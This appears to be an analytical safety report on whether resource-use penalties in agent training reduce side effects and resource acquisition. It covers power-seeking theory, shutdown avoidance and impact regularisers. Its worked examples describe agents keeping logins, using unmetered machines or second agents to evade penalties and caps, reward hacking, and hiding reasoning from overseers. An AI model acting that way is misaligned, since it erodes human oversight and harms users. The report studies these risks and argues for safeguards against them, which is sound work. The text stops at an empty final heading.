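# Do penalties on resource use make AI agents safer?

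## What resource-use penalties are and why they might make agents safer

In this report, an AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by sending requests, known as tool calls, to outside programs such as a shell, a browser or a search engine. To fix a bug, an agent may search the code, read several files, edit one, run the tests and edit again. A long job can take hundreds of calls. Both the calls and the text the model writes between them take time and cost money, so developers often train agents with a resource-use penalty, which lowers the agent's training score as it uses more calls, steps, text or computing time.

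Developers usually penalize resource use to save money. But some of the harm that people fear from agents comes from agents doing or taking too much, so these penalties might also make agents safer. Whether they do depends on what the penalties count and what the agent learns from them.

### How the penalty enters training

Agents learn much of their behaviour through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how this works for a commercial coding agent. The developers sample a problem, have the agent attempt it several separate times, and give each attempt a score, called the reward, based on the quality of the solution. They then adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make whatever the agent did in the better attempts more likely. Over many problems, the agent picks up habits that nobody wrote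 down as instructions.

A reward that depends only on success does not discourage waste. In *Translate-R1*, Jayarao, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model that could call a translation tool up to twice before answering questions in 22 languages. Every correct answer earned full reward, however many calls the model made. The model ended up calling the tool twice on nearly every input, even when the answer was a number or a single letter and a second translation could not help. In *Learning When Not to Act*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe the same overuse in agents with search engines and Python interpreters. Their extreme example is an agent that runs a program to work out 1 + 1. They note that unnecessary calls use computation, cause delay and add charges from services that bill per use.

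The simplest remedy is to subtract a charge:

R = success − λ × (resource use)

Success is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 if it does not, and the penalty weight λ is the reward subtracted for each unit of resource use. Suppose that λ is 0.01 per tool call and that an agent makes four attempts at the same bug. One attempt succeeds in 10 calls and scores 0.90, and another succeeds in 30 calls and scores 0.70. A third fails after 5 calls and scores −0.05, and a fourth fails after 40 calls and scores −0.40. The average is about 0.29. Methods of this kind compare each attempt with the average of its group, so training makes both successes more likely, especially the short one, and both failures less likely, especially the long one.

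When all four attempts at an easy task succeed, their scores differ only because of the number of calls, so the agent learns only to make fewer calls. Some training methods also divide the score differences within a group of attempts by their spread. Cursor omits this step because it greatly magnifies small differences in behaviour among equally correct attempts.

The penalty weight sets how much a call must raise the chance of success to be worth making. At a weight of 0.01, another call improves the agent's expected score only if it raises that chance by more than one percentage point. A task that takes more than 100 calls is not worth attempting, because even a success would score below the zero the agent gets for doing nothing.

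Developers can count almost anything they can log, including calls, steps, seconds, dollars, processor-hours, and tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). Cursor uses a weighted mix of the number of calls, the number of turns, and the tokens in the model's thinking, tool calls, tool outputs and final message. *FrogNano* (2026), a paper on training a small coding agent, counts only the tokens that the agent generates, and penalizes only successful runs that exceed a threshold. Agents aren't penalized for using resources that developers don't count. Under the *FrogNano* scheme, an agent could print an enormous file to its screen, and only the short command that printed it would count toward the penalty.

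Cursor says it penalises resource use for the sake of the customer, who has to wait for the answer, so the agent should be quick on easy requests and free to think longer on hard ones. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, uses a hard cap instead. It describes a record of what the user has authorised, with fields for a maximum cost and a latest time, and requires a timer after which the agent must stop. An agent can accept a penalty and keep going if success is worth enough, whereas a cap enforced by the surrounding software ends the run.

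### Fewer actions and fewer side effects

The case for penalties as a safety measure rests on three claims: that fewer actions mean fewer side effects, that a penalty on resources discourages agents from acquiring them, and that agents that learn to use less in training will also use less in new situations. Any of these claims could be true without the others.

A side effect is a change to the world that the task did not require and the user did not ask for. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the standard example of a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room. The robot will probably knock over a vase in its path, because knocking it over does not affect the reward. For software agents, OpenAI lists direct spending, sending emails, deleting files, expanding permissions and delegating work to another agent. It adds, as a mild example, that just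 generating tokens may use up the user's time and money. To that extent, resource use is itself a side effect, and a penalty reduces it directly.

The broader claim is that an agent that takes fewer actions is less likely to break something. If every action carried an independent 1% chance of breaking something, an agent that took 40 actions would do so in about 33% of its runs, and one that took 10 actions in about 10%. This reasoning holds only if the actions that the penalty removes are about as risky as the ones that remain, which seems doubtful. A single command can delete a directory, while precautions take extra calls. OpenAI recommends backing up the current state and trying a dry run before an irreversible step, and also recording what the agent did and how to reverse it. A flat penalty on every call penalizes these precautions too.

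Some evidence suggests that flat penalties remove useful calls along with useless ones. When Jayarao and colleagues penalized a model by a fixed amount for each translation, it scored 48.7 on question answering in less common languages, compared with 74.5 when they penalized translation only where the model had shown it could manage without it. Translation is not a safety precaution, so the result does not establish that agents would skip backups in the same way, but it makes that worry reasonable.

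A more direct way to limit side effects is an impact regulariser, a penalty on how much the agent changes the world. The deposit on a rented flat is an everyday version: when the tenant leaves, the landlord compares the flat with the inventory from the first day and deducts money for the differences. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write the general form as

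R = R_spec − λ × d(s, b)

where R_spec is the reward that the designer specified, s is the actual state of the world, b is a baseline such as the state that would have come about had the agent done nothing, and d measures the distance between them. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) has the same structure, an ordinary goal minus a scaled penalty for impact.

A resource-use penalty has the same form, but it measures what the agent used rather than what happened to the world. In the rented flat, it corresponds to an electricity meter. A tenant who tries to save electricity may leave the stove on less often, which makes a fire less likely, but drilling through a water pipe uses almost no power. A resource-use penalty is therefore at best a weak impact regulariser. Its advantage is convenience. Amodei and colleagues say the hard part of impact regularisation is formally defining "change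 to the environment", whereas any developer can count tool calls.

### Using a resource and holding it

Resource acquisition means gaining lasting control of compute, money, access or permissions. Copying the key to a neighbour's shed is acquisition because it gives lasting access, whereas borrowing the neighbour's ladder for an afternoon is only use.

The reason to expect AI agents to acquire resources is instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different goals give an agent reason to seek the same means. Money, for example, helps both a person who wants to travel and a person who wants to open a bakery. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, imagines a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. More computing power would improve its play and more money would buy chess books and tutors, so even this goal gives it a reason to break into computers and rob banks.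 *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) makes the same point about a machine that proves theorems, whose chance of success rises with each increment of time, physical security or computing power.

Researchers disagree about how much follows from this. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that resources would help with many goals from the claim that agents will pursue them. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, thinks the thesis is at least partly true but may predict little, because we cannot always tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. Thorstad mainly criticizes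 the argument that AI systems will seize enough power to disempower humanity. The question about penalties rests on a much weaker claim, that an agent has some reason to get an extra server or password if it would raise the agent's chance of success. A penalty might or might not outweigh that reason.

A resource-use penalty gives an agent a reason to use less, but the agent may still seek more resources. *Basic AI drives*, an entry in the LessWrong online community's wiki, mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible as a rare case in which the goal itself would limit the system's growth and power. An agent under a resource-use penalty has a different objective, because it is rewarded for success as well as penalized for resource use. Omohundro treats acquiring resources and using them efficiently as separate tendencies that one agent can have at once. The chess robot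 would look for more computers and also write a more efficient search algorithm to run on them.

A penalty on server time doesn't account for access that an agent keeps after finishing a task. Suppose two agents each need a server to run some slow tests. One rents a server for an hour, runs the tests and closes the account. The other rents a server for ten minutes, runs the tests and saves the login in a file where its later runs can find it. If the penalty is 0.06 per server-hour, the first agent loses 0.06 of reward and the second loses 0.01. The second agent scores better, even though it can still run programs on a machine that its user may have forgotten.

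The penalty measures the resources an agent uses during the run, whereas acquisition concerns what it still holds when the run is over. Unless the developers also penalise retained logins, the agent loses no reward by keeping one, and it may even gain if the login saves calls on a later task that earns reward. Amodei and colleagues draw a similar distinction when they discuss penalising influence. They suggest it would be better if a cleaning robot did not carry a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics, even if it never meant to use the water there. OpenAI uses a rule instead of a penalty. Its models must not pursue compute, data or credentials as ends in themselves, and the *Model Spec* classes resource acquisition as a high-risk activity that requires explicit authorisation.

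### Whether thrift outlasts training

A training penalty applies only during training. When a customer runs the finished agent, nobody computes a reward, so an extra call incurs no penalty. Any remaining protection comes from habits the agent learned in training. The hoped-for reductions in side effects and resource acquisition therefore depend on those habits carrying over to situations that the training tasks did not contain.

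An agent with a good training record may have learned to take no more than the task needs, or only to keep one particular count low. In a sealed coding environment with nothing worth acquiring, both habits earn the same score. When an agent does well in training but pursues the wrong goal in a new setting, researchers call it goal misgeneralisation. Thorstad recounts two examples. One agent had learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Another had learned to harvest trees where they were abundant, and it chopped them as fast as it could in environments that had fewer, deforesting them.

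Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about language models from such cases, because they involve very simple systems, and any current language model can explain why hoarding keys would be a mistake. This is a fair point about the examples, but the supporting evidence is a chatbot's answers to hypothetical questions. That is weaker evidence than a record of what agents do with real tools, which is needed to test whether an agent has a habit of thrift.

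### Three worries about the penalties

Even a penalty that works as intended on most tasks could fail in other ways. An agent may lower its measured use without lowering its real use, for instance by shifting work to an unmetered resource. The penalty depends on resource use rather than risk, so a short, destructive command is penalised less than a long, careful search. The pressure to be brief may also encourage concealment, if the agent learns to leave out the reasoning and reports that people need to oversee it.

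Evading the penalty would be a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training signal without doing what it was meant to measure. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that might switch off its vision so that it finds no mess. Training experiments give the most direct evidence on evasion, provided they log the resources the penalty doesn't cover as well as those it does. Anecdotes are hard to interpret. For example, Cursor noticed that its model left long chains of reasoning in code comments and sometimes used only the terminal, but it does not say that the length penalty caused either habit.

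Testing whether penalties on resource use track risk requires evidence that records resource use and harm together. Behavioural tests and incident reports can supply this evidence, and toy environments allow a comparison with formal impact measures. To study concealment, experiments can compare an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before acting, with and without the penalty. Both Cursor and *FrogNano* penalise that text. Researchers can use incentive theory to work out when a penalty of a given size should deter an agent from acquiring resources, but only if the agent responds to the penalty as the theory assumes.

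## When a charge on resources deters acquisition, in theory

Suppose that training works perfectly, so that the agent always chooses whatever gives it the highest expected score, penalty included. Real agents don't always do this, but the assumption lets us work out what a resource-use penalty encourages. The penalty could reduce harm by limiting exposure, because an agent that makes fewer calls has fewer chances to break something. It could also deter the agent from acquiring an extra resource, if doing so would lose the agent more reward than the resource brings in.

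### Fewer calls, fewer chances of harm

If each call independently has a 0.5% chance of causing a side effect, cutting a run from ten calls to three lowers the chance of at least one side effect from about 4.9% to about 1.5%.

The whole 4.9% risk could instead come from one call, a command that deletes old log files, while the other nine calls only read. If the task is to free up disk space, the agent can drop seven of the reads but not the deletion, so the risk stays at 4.9%. The risk may even rise if one of the dropped reads listed the files that the command was about to delete. If the deletion goes wrong 10% of the time without that list, the three-call run is about twice as likely to go wrong as the ten-call run.

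An agent under a penalty gives up the calls that add least to its chance of success. The safety gain is the risk those calls carried minus the protection they gave. The gain could be large if the agent tends to restart a live server whenever it gets stuck, because those wasted calls are risky, but there is little to gain if it tends to reread files.

### The price at which acquisition stops paying

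Deterrence is a matter of comparing two amounts of reward. An agent gains by acquiring a resource when

Δp × V > λ × Δc

Here Δp is the rise in its chance of success, V is the reward for success, λ is the penalty weight, and Δc is the number of metered calls needed to get the resource minus any that the resource saves.

In an invented example where success is worth 1, an agent working on a software bug could get administrator access to a build server in two calls, which would raise its chance of success by 0.04. If the penalty weight is 0.01 per call, the total penalty is 0.02, so the agent does better by getting access. Raising the weight to 0.03 brings the penalty to 0.06, which is more than the access is worth. The penalty deters acquisition as intended when the weight is above 0.02.

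The same agent could also try its fix on a copy of the database first. This safety check also takes two calls, and it raises the chance of success by 0.05. At a weight of 0.03, the agent drops both the check and the access. In the narrow range between 0.02 and 0.025, it drops the access but keeps the check, only because the check adds slightly more to the chance of success than the access does. If the check added 0.03, the agent would drop it at a lower weight than the access.

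Many precautions would fare worse under a charge on resources. Backing up a user's unrelated files doesn't raise the agent's chance of success, because the reward doesn't count those files, so any positive charge makes the backup a net loss. A charge also weakens the case for gathering information before acting. Tarsney cites Good's theorem, under which free information never has negative value for an agent that maximizes expected utility, because the agent can ignore what it learns. Under a charge, information is no longer free, so the agent may do better to act without it.

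The charge can also make acquisition more attractive. An agent might find a machine whose activity nobody logs. Setting it up takes one metered call, and the agent can then use it for work that would otherwise take five. The machine doesn't change the chance of success, so without a penalty the agent gains nothing by acquiring it. With a penalty weight of 0.03 per call, the machine saves a net four calls and is worth 0.12. The penalty creates the motive to acquire the machine, and a heavier penalty strengthens that motive.

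| Option | Rise in chance of success | Net metered calls | Worth at λ = 0 | Worth at λ = 0.01 | Worth at λ = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get administrator access | 0.04 | +2 | 0.04 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Run the safety check | 0.05 | +2 | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| Set up the unmetered machine | 0 | −4 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

A penalty therefore deters acquisition only when acquiring the resource raises metered use. Developers can sometimes fix this by metering more of the agent's resource use, but they would have to know about the other machine to count the work done there. If they counted those five pieces of work at the same rate, setting up the machine would mean one extra call overall and a loss of 0.03.

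### Gains that the charge leaves untouched

A penalty on calls ignores the access an agent keeps and discourages giving it back, since revoking access takes a call. At a weight of 0.03, an agent that revokes its own access at the end of the job loses 0.03 and gains nothing, so the penalty slightly favours leaving the access in place. A separate penalty of 0.05 for each credential the agent still holds at the end would reverse this, leaving the agent 0.02 better off for each one it revokes. This requires an inventory of what the agent holds, which is harder to produce than a count of calls. Attainable utility preservation, an impact regulariser, instead penalizes changes in the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals.

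Lasting access also brings gains in later runs. Suppose that it adds only 0.01 to the chance of success in each run. Acquiring it takes two calls with a charge of 0.03 each, or 0.06 in total, so an agent that cares only about the current run leaves it alone. For an agent that counts later runs equally, the gains exceed the charge once the access has served more than six runs. How far ahead an agent looks depends on its training. If every attempt starts in a fresh environment and developers score it separately, the reward doesn't favour investing in later attempts. If they score long chains of tasks together, on a machine that keeps its files, the reward favours that investment.

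Some developers apply the penalty only to successful runs, as the *FrogNano* scheme does. There is a good reason for this, since charging for failures can teach an agent to give up early on hard tasks. In its simplest form the reward becomes

R = success × (1 − λ × calls)

and a failed run scores zero whether it took five calls or five hundred. This changes when acquisition pays. Let the ordinary plan take ten calls, so that at a weight of 0.03 a success earns 0.70. With the two extra calls for administrator access, a success earns 0.64. On an easy task, where the access raises the chance of success from 0.90 to 0.94, the expected reward falls from 0.63 to about 0.60 and the agent declines. On a hard task, where the chance goes from 0.10 to 0.14, the expected reward rises from 0.07 to about 0.09 and the agent takes the access. With these figures it does so whenever its chance of success would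 otherwise be below about 43%. A flat charge at the same weight would deter it in both cases. Gating the penalty on success thus weakens deterrence on the tasks where an agent is struggling, and those may well be the tasks on which it would look hardest for another way through.

A small charge also does little to deter acquisition when the resource greatly improves the agent's chance of success. Suppose a password raises the agent's chance of finishing a task from 5% to 90%. If the password takes two calls to get, the weight would have to exceed 0.425 per call to deter the agent. At that weight, the charge for any three calls exceeds the value of a success, so the agent would not attempt anything that takes more than two. No single weight can deter acquisition in such cases and still leave the agent useful. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* gives a related result for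 a wide range of decision procedures, including imperfect ones. As the power at stake grows, a larger share of the possible parameter settings leads to power-seeking.

### Charges and hard caps

A hard cap avoids this last problem, because an agent can't exceed it by accepting a penalty. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat hard constraints as determining which plans are feasible, rather than as penalties to weigh when comparing plans.

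Below the cap, however, calls carry no penalty. If the agent's ordinary plan takes ten calls and the cap is fourteen, it has room for both the safety check and the administrator access, and it takes both because each one helps it succeed. With a cap of twelve, it has room for only one and picks the check, which helps more. With a cap of ten, it takes the access only if it can drop two other calls that together add less than 0.04 to its chance of success. The unmetered machine is useful only when the cap is tight enough that four more calls would help.

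A loose cap does nothing to discourage an agent from acquiring resources along the way, while a tight one gives it reasons to look for ways around the limit, such as using a second agent with its own allowance. A cap, unlike a charge, limits the worst case. If each call has a 0.5% risk of a side effect, a cap of forty calls keeps the total risk to about 18%, however much the agent stands to gain from continuing. But a cap can also cause damage by stopping a run halfway, for instance after the agent has deleted an old table and before it has written the new one.

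Developers can combine a small charge, which reduces waste, with a cap, which stops the rare run in which the stakes outweigh the charge. The combination still does little to prevent lasting access, because an agent may need only a single call to obtain a key that works for years. Like a cap, requiring approval before an agent can create new credentials rules out some plans, including those that would gain lasting access this way without approval.

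### Why resources help with most goals

The access and the password in these examples helped because the examples assumed that they would. The theory of instrumental convergence tries to establish how often resources help when nobody knows what the agent wants. Its simplest result needs almost no assumptions. Give an agent more options while leaving all its old ones in place at no extra cost, and the best it can do cannot get worse:

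best value with more options ≥ best value with fewer options

Sienicki and Sienicki state this result and its limits. The two sides may be equal, since the new options may be useless. The inequality also holds only if acquiring the options has no drawbacks. In practice, acquiring them takes time, changes the environment, and may provoke a response. If the agent is charged k for the options, it gains only if the best value rises by more than k, which is the deterrence condition again.

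*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) builds a fuller model on the same idea. Its agent acts in a world divided into regions, and the agent's pool of resources determines which actions it can take in each. The agent cares only about the final state of the regions and is indifferent to some of them. Because resources only add to the available actions, having more never leaves the agent worse off, and it will take an action that enlarges its pool unless its goals give it a specific reason not to. The paper calls a plan a "cheap lunch" if it ties up resources for a while but doesn't permanently reduce the pool. Solar panels are an example because they eventually generate as much energy as it took to build them.

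In this model, spending matters only through its effect on what the agent can do afterwards. A resource-use penalty also makes each unit spent a loss in itself, which is enough to make some acquisitions unattractive. It does not discourage acquisitions that save more of the metered resource than they use. An agent that spends two calls writing a script that later saves it five comes out ahead by three, and the penalty rewards it for doing so. Developers usually want this. The penalty likewise rewards an agent for acquiring the unmetered machine if doing so saves more of the metered resource than it uses.

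The best-known theorems are due to Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their agent moves among a finite number of states, each of which gives a fixed reward, and it discounts future rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1. A γ close to 1 means that the agent cares about the distant future almost as much as about the present. They define the power of a state s as

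POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

V\*(s) is the value of the best plan starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the agent can no longer influence. E is the average over a range of possible reward functions, and the fraction in front keeps the result on the scale of a single step's reward. Power in this sense is how well the agent could do from a state, averaged over the goals it might have.

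In a simple example, an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room with two states and stay in whichever it prefers. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. The room has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. A room with three states would have a power of 3/4, and one with ten would have a power of 10/11, so each additional state adds less power than the one before.

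Turner and colleagues define "most" goals by taking any reward function and shuffling its rewards among the states. They prove that if one branch contains a copy of all the options in another, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the larger branch as favour the smaller. Shutdown offers only one permanent option, so agents that maximize their long-run average reward tend to avoid it. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it best to stay away from the ghosts, even though most of those functions look nothing like the game's own scoring. Resource acquisition is the part of this work that matters most for penalties, but Turner and colleagues have only conjectured that when γ is close to 1, the best plans tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

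Rewards in these theorems depend only on the agent's state, so reaching a better-equipped state carries no penalty in itself. To see the effect of adding a charge to the fork, suppose the agent cares only about its long-run average reward and loses k on every step it spends in the two-state room. Without the charge, the room is the better choice for two thirds of random reward functions, because the highest of three random draws is twice as likely to be in the room as in the shutdown state. With the charge, the share is 2/3 − k + k³/3. A charge of 0.03 per step lowers the share from 67% to 64%, and a charge of about 0.17 is needed to bring it below half. In this toy case, a small charge deters only the agents that had little to gain from the room.

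A one-off charge, however large, would not change the share, because it has no effect on the average reward over an unlimited future. For an agent with a very long horizon, then, a penalty on the calls needed to obtain a resource does not deter acquisition. Only a charge that recurs for as long as the agent holds the resource could deter it. This is an extreme case, since most language-model agents train on tasks that end, but it is the case to which the resource conjecture applies.

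Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover only optimal plans in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, whereas trained agents are rarely optimal. Even in that setting, seeking power is not always the best choice. They construct a small environment in which one first step leads to more power than another (3/4 against 2/3) but is the best step for only a third of reward functions. This can happen because power measures how well an agent does on average across goals, and a step can have a high average without being the best one for most goals.

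### Having a resource and pursuing it

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, distinguishes much as Thorstad does between what would be useful to have and what an agent will pursue, but emphasizes the drawbacks of pursuing it. Being a billionaire would help with many plans, but it can still make sense not to try to become one, because trying takes time and is likely to fail. Having more options can also be a burden, since choosing among them takes effort. AI agents face a version of this burden, because descriptions of their tools take up tokens in the prompt.

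One of Gallow's cases comes close to a resource-use penalty. An AI has the sole goal of delivering a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. It would be irrational for the AI to stop to hoard resources or develop new technology, because that would only delay the milk. "As soon as possible" acts as a penalty on time, which deters acquisition completely only if every acquisition would slow the AI down. If taking a neighbour's unlocked bicycle would halve the trip time, the same goal gives the AI a reason to take it.

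Gallow also models an agent with random desires, and finds that it is biased towards choices that leave it more choices later but has no general bias towards acquiring resources. Tarsney is somewhat more favourable to the thesis. In Tarsney's model, an agent with random goals moves through a branching series of decisions and cares only about the final outcome. From each position it can bring about a set of lotteries, or probability distributions over outcomes. The agent is more likely to choose one position over another if it offers all the same lotteries plus others. If the position extends the range of lotteries in every direction, as extra money, energy or compute might, the agent almost certainly chooses it, and will accept a small enough cost or risk to get there.

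A charge on calls disrupts this comparison because it makes finishing the job in twelve calls worse than finishing it in ten. An agent that has spent two calls on access can no longer finish in ten, so it has lost an option it had before, and the result about larger sets no longer applies. Only the point about small charges still holds. An agent that would gain from a resource will acquire it if the charge is below some threshold and refrain if the charge is above it, but that threshold cannot be derived from the general theory.

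Tarsney proves that this kind of gap is unavoidable, because no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and also predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. For example, an agent might choose between two positions that each lead to one of ten outcomes. In the first position, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that dislikes only one outcome has a 1.00 chance of getting an outcome it likes from the first position and about 0.92 from the second. For an agent that wants only one outcome, the chances are 0.11 and 0.25. We therefore can't say which position is more powerful, in a sense that predicts the agent's choice, without knowing which kind of agent it is.

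The theory is more predictive when an agent has a real chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome almost for certain. In Tarsney's analysis, most agents would find that tempting unless their prospects were already very good or seeking power had very large downsides. A charge low enough for an agent to get its ordinary work done would not be that large a downside. Tarsney also raises the possibility that an agent might be averse to power-seeking itself, even where power would serve its goals. Such an aversion could restrain the agent when the stakes are high, which a charge per call cannot do, but a penalty that treats a request for new permissions like any other call does not train the agent to have that aversion.

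Thorstad objects to counting goals at all. In the environment that Turner and colleagues use, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does nothing but count sheep. Dreamland has more options than the rest of the environment, so by the counting argument most agents should want to go there. If they would, there is an easy way to make agents harmless. If they would not, because all those states amount to the same thing, then the number of states was never a good guide to what an agent will do. Thorstad adds that shuffling an agent's values produces goals it could hardly have ended up with, just as someone who helps an old lady across the street did not narrowly avoid wanting to rob her.

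This objection also applies to the calculation for the fork, which averages over random rewards. It has less force against the deterrence condition, which takes the training reward as given. Developers know the penalty weight and can count the calls, but the chance of success is harder to determine because the agent's choice depends on its own estimate. An agent that overestimates how much a password would help will acquire it despite the penalty, and one that has never learned to weigh calls against success may respond to neither the number of calls nor the chance of success.

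## How resource use compares with formal measures of impact

The deterrence condition has a term for the calls an agent makes but none for the damage it does. Researchers who design impact regularisers instead try to measure the damage, without listing every possible harm in advance.

### Formulas for impact

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, gives an AI the objective

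U = u − μR

Here u is the AI's score on its task, R is the size of its impact, and μ is the weight on impact. The score u must have an upper limit that the AI can approach fairly easily. If u counted paperclips, the AI could make up for any impact by producing more of them. If u can't exceed 1, every plan with μR above 1 scores worse than doing nothing.

Under a penalty on resource use, a fixed reward for success likewise limits how much an agent uses. An agent whose reward was proportional to revenue would have no such limit, because it could justify any number of calls by selling more.

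Armstrong and Levinstein define R by comparing the world where the AI is switched on with the world where nobody ever managed to switch it on. Every action moves some atoms, so they describe the world with a very large number of coarse facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. In one version, R is the largest change that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of these facts. An AI that took over the world would change many of these facts, while one that filtered a few emails would not.

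The AI's own electricity consumption can't be one of the facts used to measure impact, because it differs between the two worlds being compared even when the AI does nothing important. A whole county's consumption could be one, if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation. A resource-use penalty measures only the kind of quantity that Armstrong and Levinstein leave out.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, replaced the billions of facts with something a program can calculate in a small simulated world, namely which situations the agent can still bring about. Their measure is

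d(s, s′) = (1/N) × Σ max(reach(s′, x) − reach(s, x), 0)

where s is the actual state, s′ is the baseline state, and the sum runs over all N possible states x. The term reach(s, x) is 1 if the agent is already at x, 0 if it can never get there, and in between if getting there takes time. Only losses count, because the formula replaces gains with zero.

In a room with two intact vases, for example, breaking one makes half of all states unreachable, those in which that vase is whole. If we ignore travel time, d is 1/2, and breaking both vases raises it to 3/4. An older measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state, gives 1 in both cases, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking the other.

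Attainable utility preservation (AUP) extends the idea from reaching states to achieving goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, define the agent's reward for taking action a in state s as

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R(s, a) is the ordinary task reward. The designers also pick some auxiliary goals, which can be unrelated to the task. Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could do at auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The symbol ∅ means doing nothing. PENALTY adds up how much the action changes the agent's ability to achieve each goal, compared with waiting for one step. SCALE divides this by the agent's total ability when it waits, so that the result does not depend on the units used for the goals.

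The vertical bars mean that AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this because a penalty on losses alone would not discourage an agent from hiding from people who want to switch it off. An agent that hides is better able to achieve almost any goal than one that is off. Counting gains also makes AUP relevant to resource acquisition. AUP would penalize an agent for keeping a login that would help it achieve many goals, whereas a penalty on server time would not.

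### Resource use in the same terms

These formulas all combine a baseline, a measure of deviation from it, and a weight. A resource-use penalty has the same parts.

| Penalty | Baseline | Measure of deviation | What it takes to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and Levinstein | The AI was never switched on | Change in the probabilities of many coarse facts | Predictions about the whole world |
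| Relative reachability | The agent did nothing, throughout or in the last step | Average loss of reachable states | A map of which states lead to which |
| AUP | The agent did nothing in the last step | Gain or loss of ability on auxiliary goals | An estimate of Q for each goal |
| Resource-use penalty | Zero use | The agent's own spending | A log |

The penalty in the last row needs no model of the world, because it doesn't depend on what would have happened if the agent had behaved differently. Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues say is impractical in anything more complex than a toy world. AUP scales better, but the agent has to learn the auxiliary goals before it can learn the task under the penalty.

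But a count of calls ignores most of what makes an action harmful. It doesn't even distinguish a broken vase from an intact one, whereas the older reachability measure failed to distinguish one broken vase from a hundred. The count also ignores whose property the agent affects, so deleting the agent's own temporary file counts the same as deleting a colleague's only copy of a report.

Relative reachability and AUP don't account for ownership either. AUP penalizes the loss of the colleague's report only if the loss changes the agent's own ability to achieve the auxiliary goals.

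Lindner and colleagues give an example of a penalty that measures something in the outside world but still fails. An AI runs a chemical plant and earns reward for production, minus a penalty on the mass of waste. The penalty gives it an incentive to choose a reaction that releases a little waste, most of it toxic, over one that releases a larger mass of harmless oxygen. No weight on the penalty fixes this, because a high weight shuts the plant and a low one leaves the risk of toxic waste. Counting tool calls has the same problem, because a few calls can do most of the damage.

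### A vase on the shortest path

Counting resource use can also favor the more harmful action. Krakovna and colleagues introduce side effects with an agent that has to get from one place to another as quickly as possible, with a vase on the shortest path. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a robot earns 1 for crossing a room. The direct route takes four steps, and the robot breaks the vase on the second, while the route around the vase takes six.

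With no penalty, the direct route, which breaks the vase, and the detour both score 1, so the robot has no reason to prefer either. With a penalty of 0.01 per step, the direct route scores 0.96 and the detour 0.94. At 0.05 per step, the scores are 0.80 and 0.70, so the robot gains more by breaking the vase as the penalty rises.

To apply AUP, we give the robot two auxiliary goals, putting flowers in the vase and standing by the window. Suppose it starts with an ability of 0.9 on each, and an ordinary step changes each by about 0.01. An ordinary step then has a penalty of 0.02 and a scale of 1.8. With λ at 0.67, it lowers the robot's score by about 0.007. The step that breaks the vase reduces the ability to arrange flowers from 0.9 to zero, so its penalty is 0.91 and it lowers the score by about 0.34. The direct route scores about 0.64 and the detour about 0.96. The robot therefore takes the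 detour, even if we add the charge of 0.01 per step.

Krakovna and colleagues ran an experiment with the same structure. In their Box environment, an agent on a small grid gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for every move. A box blocks the way. The agent can take the shortest path, which pushes the box into a corner where nobody can retrieve it, or a slightly longer path, which pushes the box aside. With only the penalty on moves, the agent learned to push the box into the corner. When the researchers added a penalty based on relative reachability or on attainable utility, it learned to take the longer path.

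An agent can do the same damage without a penalty on moves. Turner and colleagues used a similar grid with no such penalty, and their ordinary agent also pushed the crate into the corner. It discounted future reward by 0.4% per step, which gave it a slight reason to hurry. Even a weak preference for speed is enough when nothing in the reward favours the safer path, and a resource-use penalty adds to that preference.

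### AUP in small grid worlds

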